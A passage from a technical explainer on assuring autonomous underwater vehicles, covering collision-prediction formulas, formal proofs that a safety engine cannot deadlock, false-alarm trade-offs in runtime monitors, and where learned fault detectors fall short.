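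To predict a collision, it uses the obstacle's position $d$ and velocity $v$ relative to the vehicle. If neither changes course, they are closest after

$$t^* = -\frac{d \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

seconds, at a distance of $|d + v\,t^*|$. For example, if an obstacle is 5 metres ahead and the gap closes at 1.5 metres per second, they meet after 3.3 seconds. The model checks only the nearest moving obstacle, so it could overlook one that is farther away but approaching faster.

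Two studies verified parts of the engine's logic. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, proved that the engine cannot deadlock, which means reaching a state where it can do nothing more. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, used language models to generate the engine's state machine from written requirements. They then used a model checker to show that the state machine cannot deadlock or get caught in an endless series of internal steps. To make this check possible, they replaced the conditions on distance and speed with true-or-false variables.

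Neither result proves that the vehicle avoids collisions, since an engine that never deadlocks could still slow down too late. Proving collision avoidance would require a model of how quickly the vehicle brakes and turns. It would also require assumptions about sensing, because Foster and colleagues assume that the vehicle supplies the position and speed of every relevant obstacle. In operator-control mode, the engine doesn't intervene. The engine's advantage is that engineers can read and verify its few rules without analysing the networks that steer the vehicle.

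### False alarms, late warnings and learned monitors

A monitor that checks once per second and raises a false alarm on 1% of its checks gives about 36 false alarms per hour. A higher threshold reduces this number but delays real warnings. The BlueROV2, for instance, stops to search only after it has lost the pipe for 120 seconds, because parts of the pipe may be buried. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 120 metres in that time.

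*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a type of statistical test that limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. For illustration, suppose a healthy vehicle deviates noticeably from its model with a probability of at most 10% at each step, whatever happened before. The monitor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each deviation and by 5/9 after each normal step. For a healthy vehicle, the score therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

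Three deviations at the start raise the alarm, because the score reaches 125. But after ten normal steps the score has fallen to about 0.003, and it takes seven deviations in a row to reach 100. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would make the monitor react faster, but the 1% limit would no longer apply to the whole mission.

Some warnings may come too late whatever the threshold. In the pipeline experiment, a vehicle that starts 12 metres from the pipe is only 2 metres outside the 10-metre limit. If it approaches at 25 degrees and 1.5 metres per second, it crosses the limit in about 3 seconds. A monitor that needs four observations, one per second, might not notice a stuck fin in time. If the same vehicle started 22 metres away and approached at 5 degrees, it would have about 90 seconds. Engineers should therefore add the time the monitor needs to the time the response takes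 to work, and compare the total with the time available in the worst allowed starting state.

Learned monitors can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. The BlueROV2's fault detector was about 93% accurate in validation but 84% on missions with sharper turns. Its confidence score did not reliably identify its mistakes. When Stojcsics and colleagues accepted only diagnoses with a score above 0.99, they rejected 81% of diagnoses, most of them correct. The separate component identified mistakes much better, but it was trained on the same simulated data as the detector.

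*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is only valid if its input correctly represents the system's state. This makes A5 especially hard to monitor. If the detector misses an obstacle, its output looks the same as it does in open water, so a monitor that receives only this output cannot catch the mistake. An independent sensor could help, such as an echo sounder that measures the distance ahead without a neural network. If the echo sounder reports something 10 metres away while the detector reports nothing, the vehicle can slow down before it is clear which is right.
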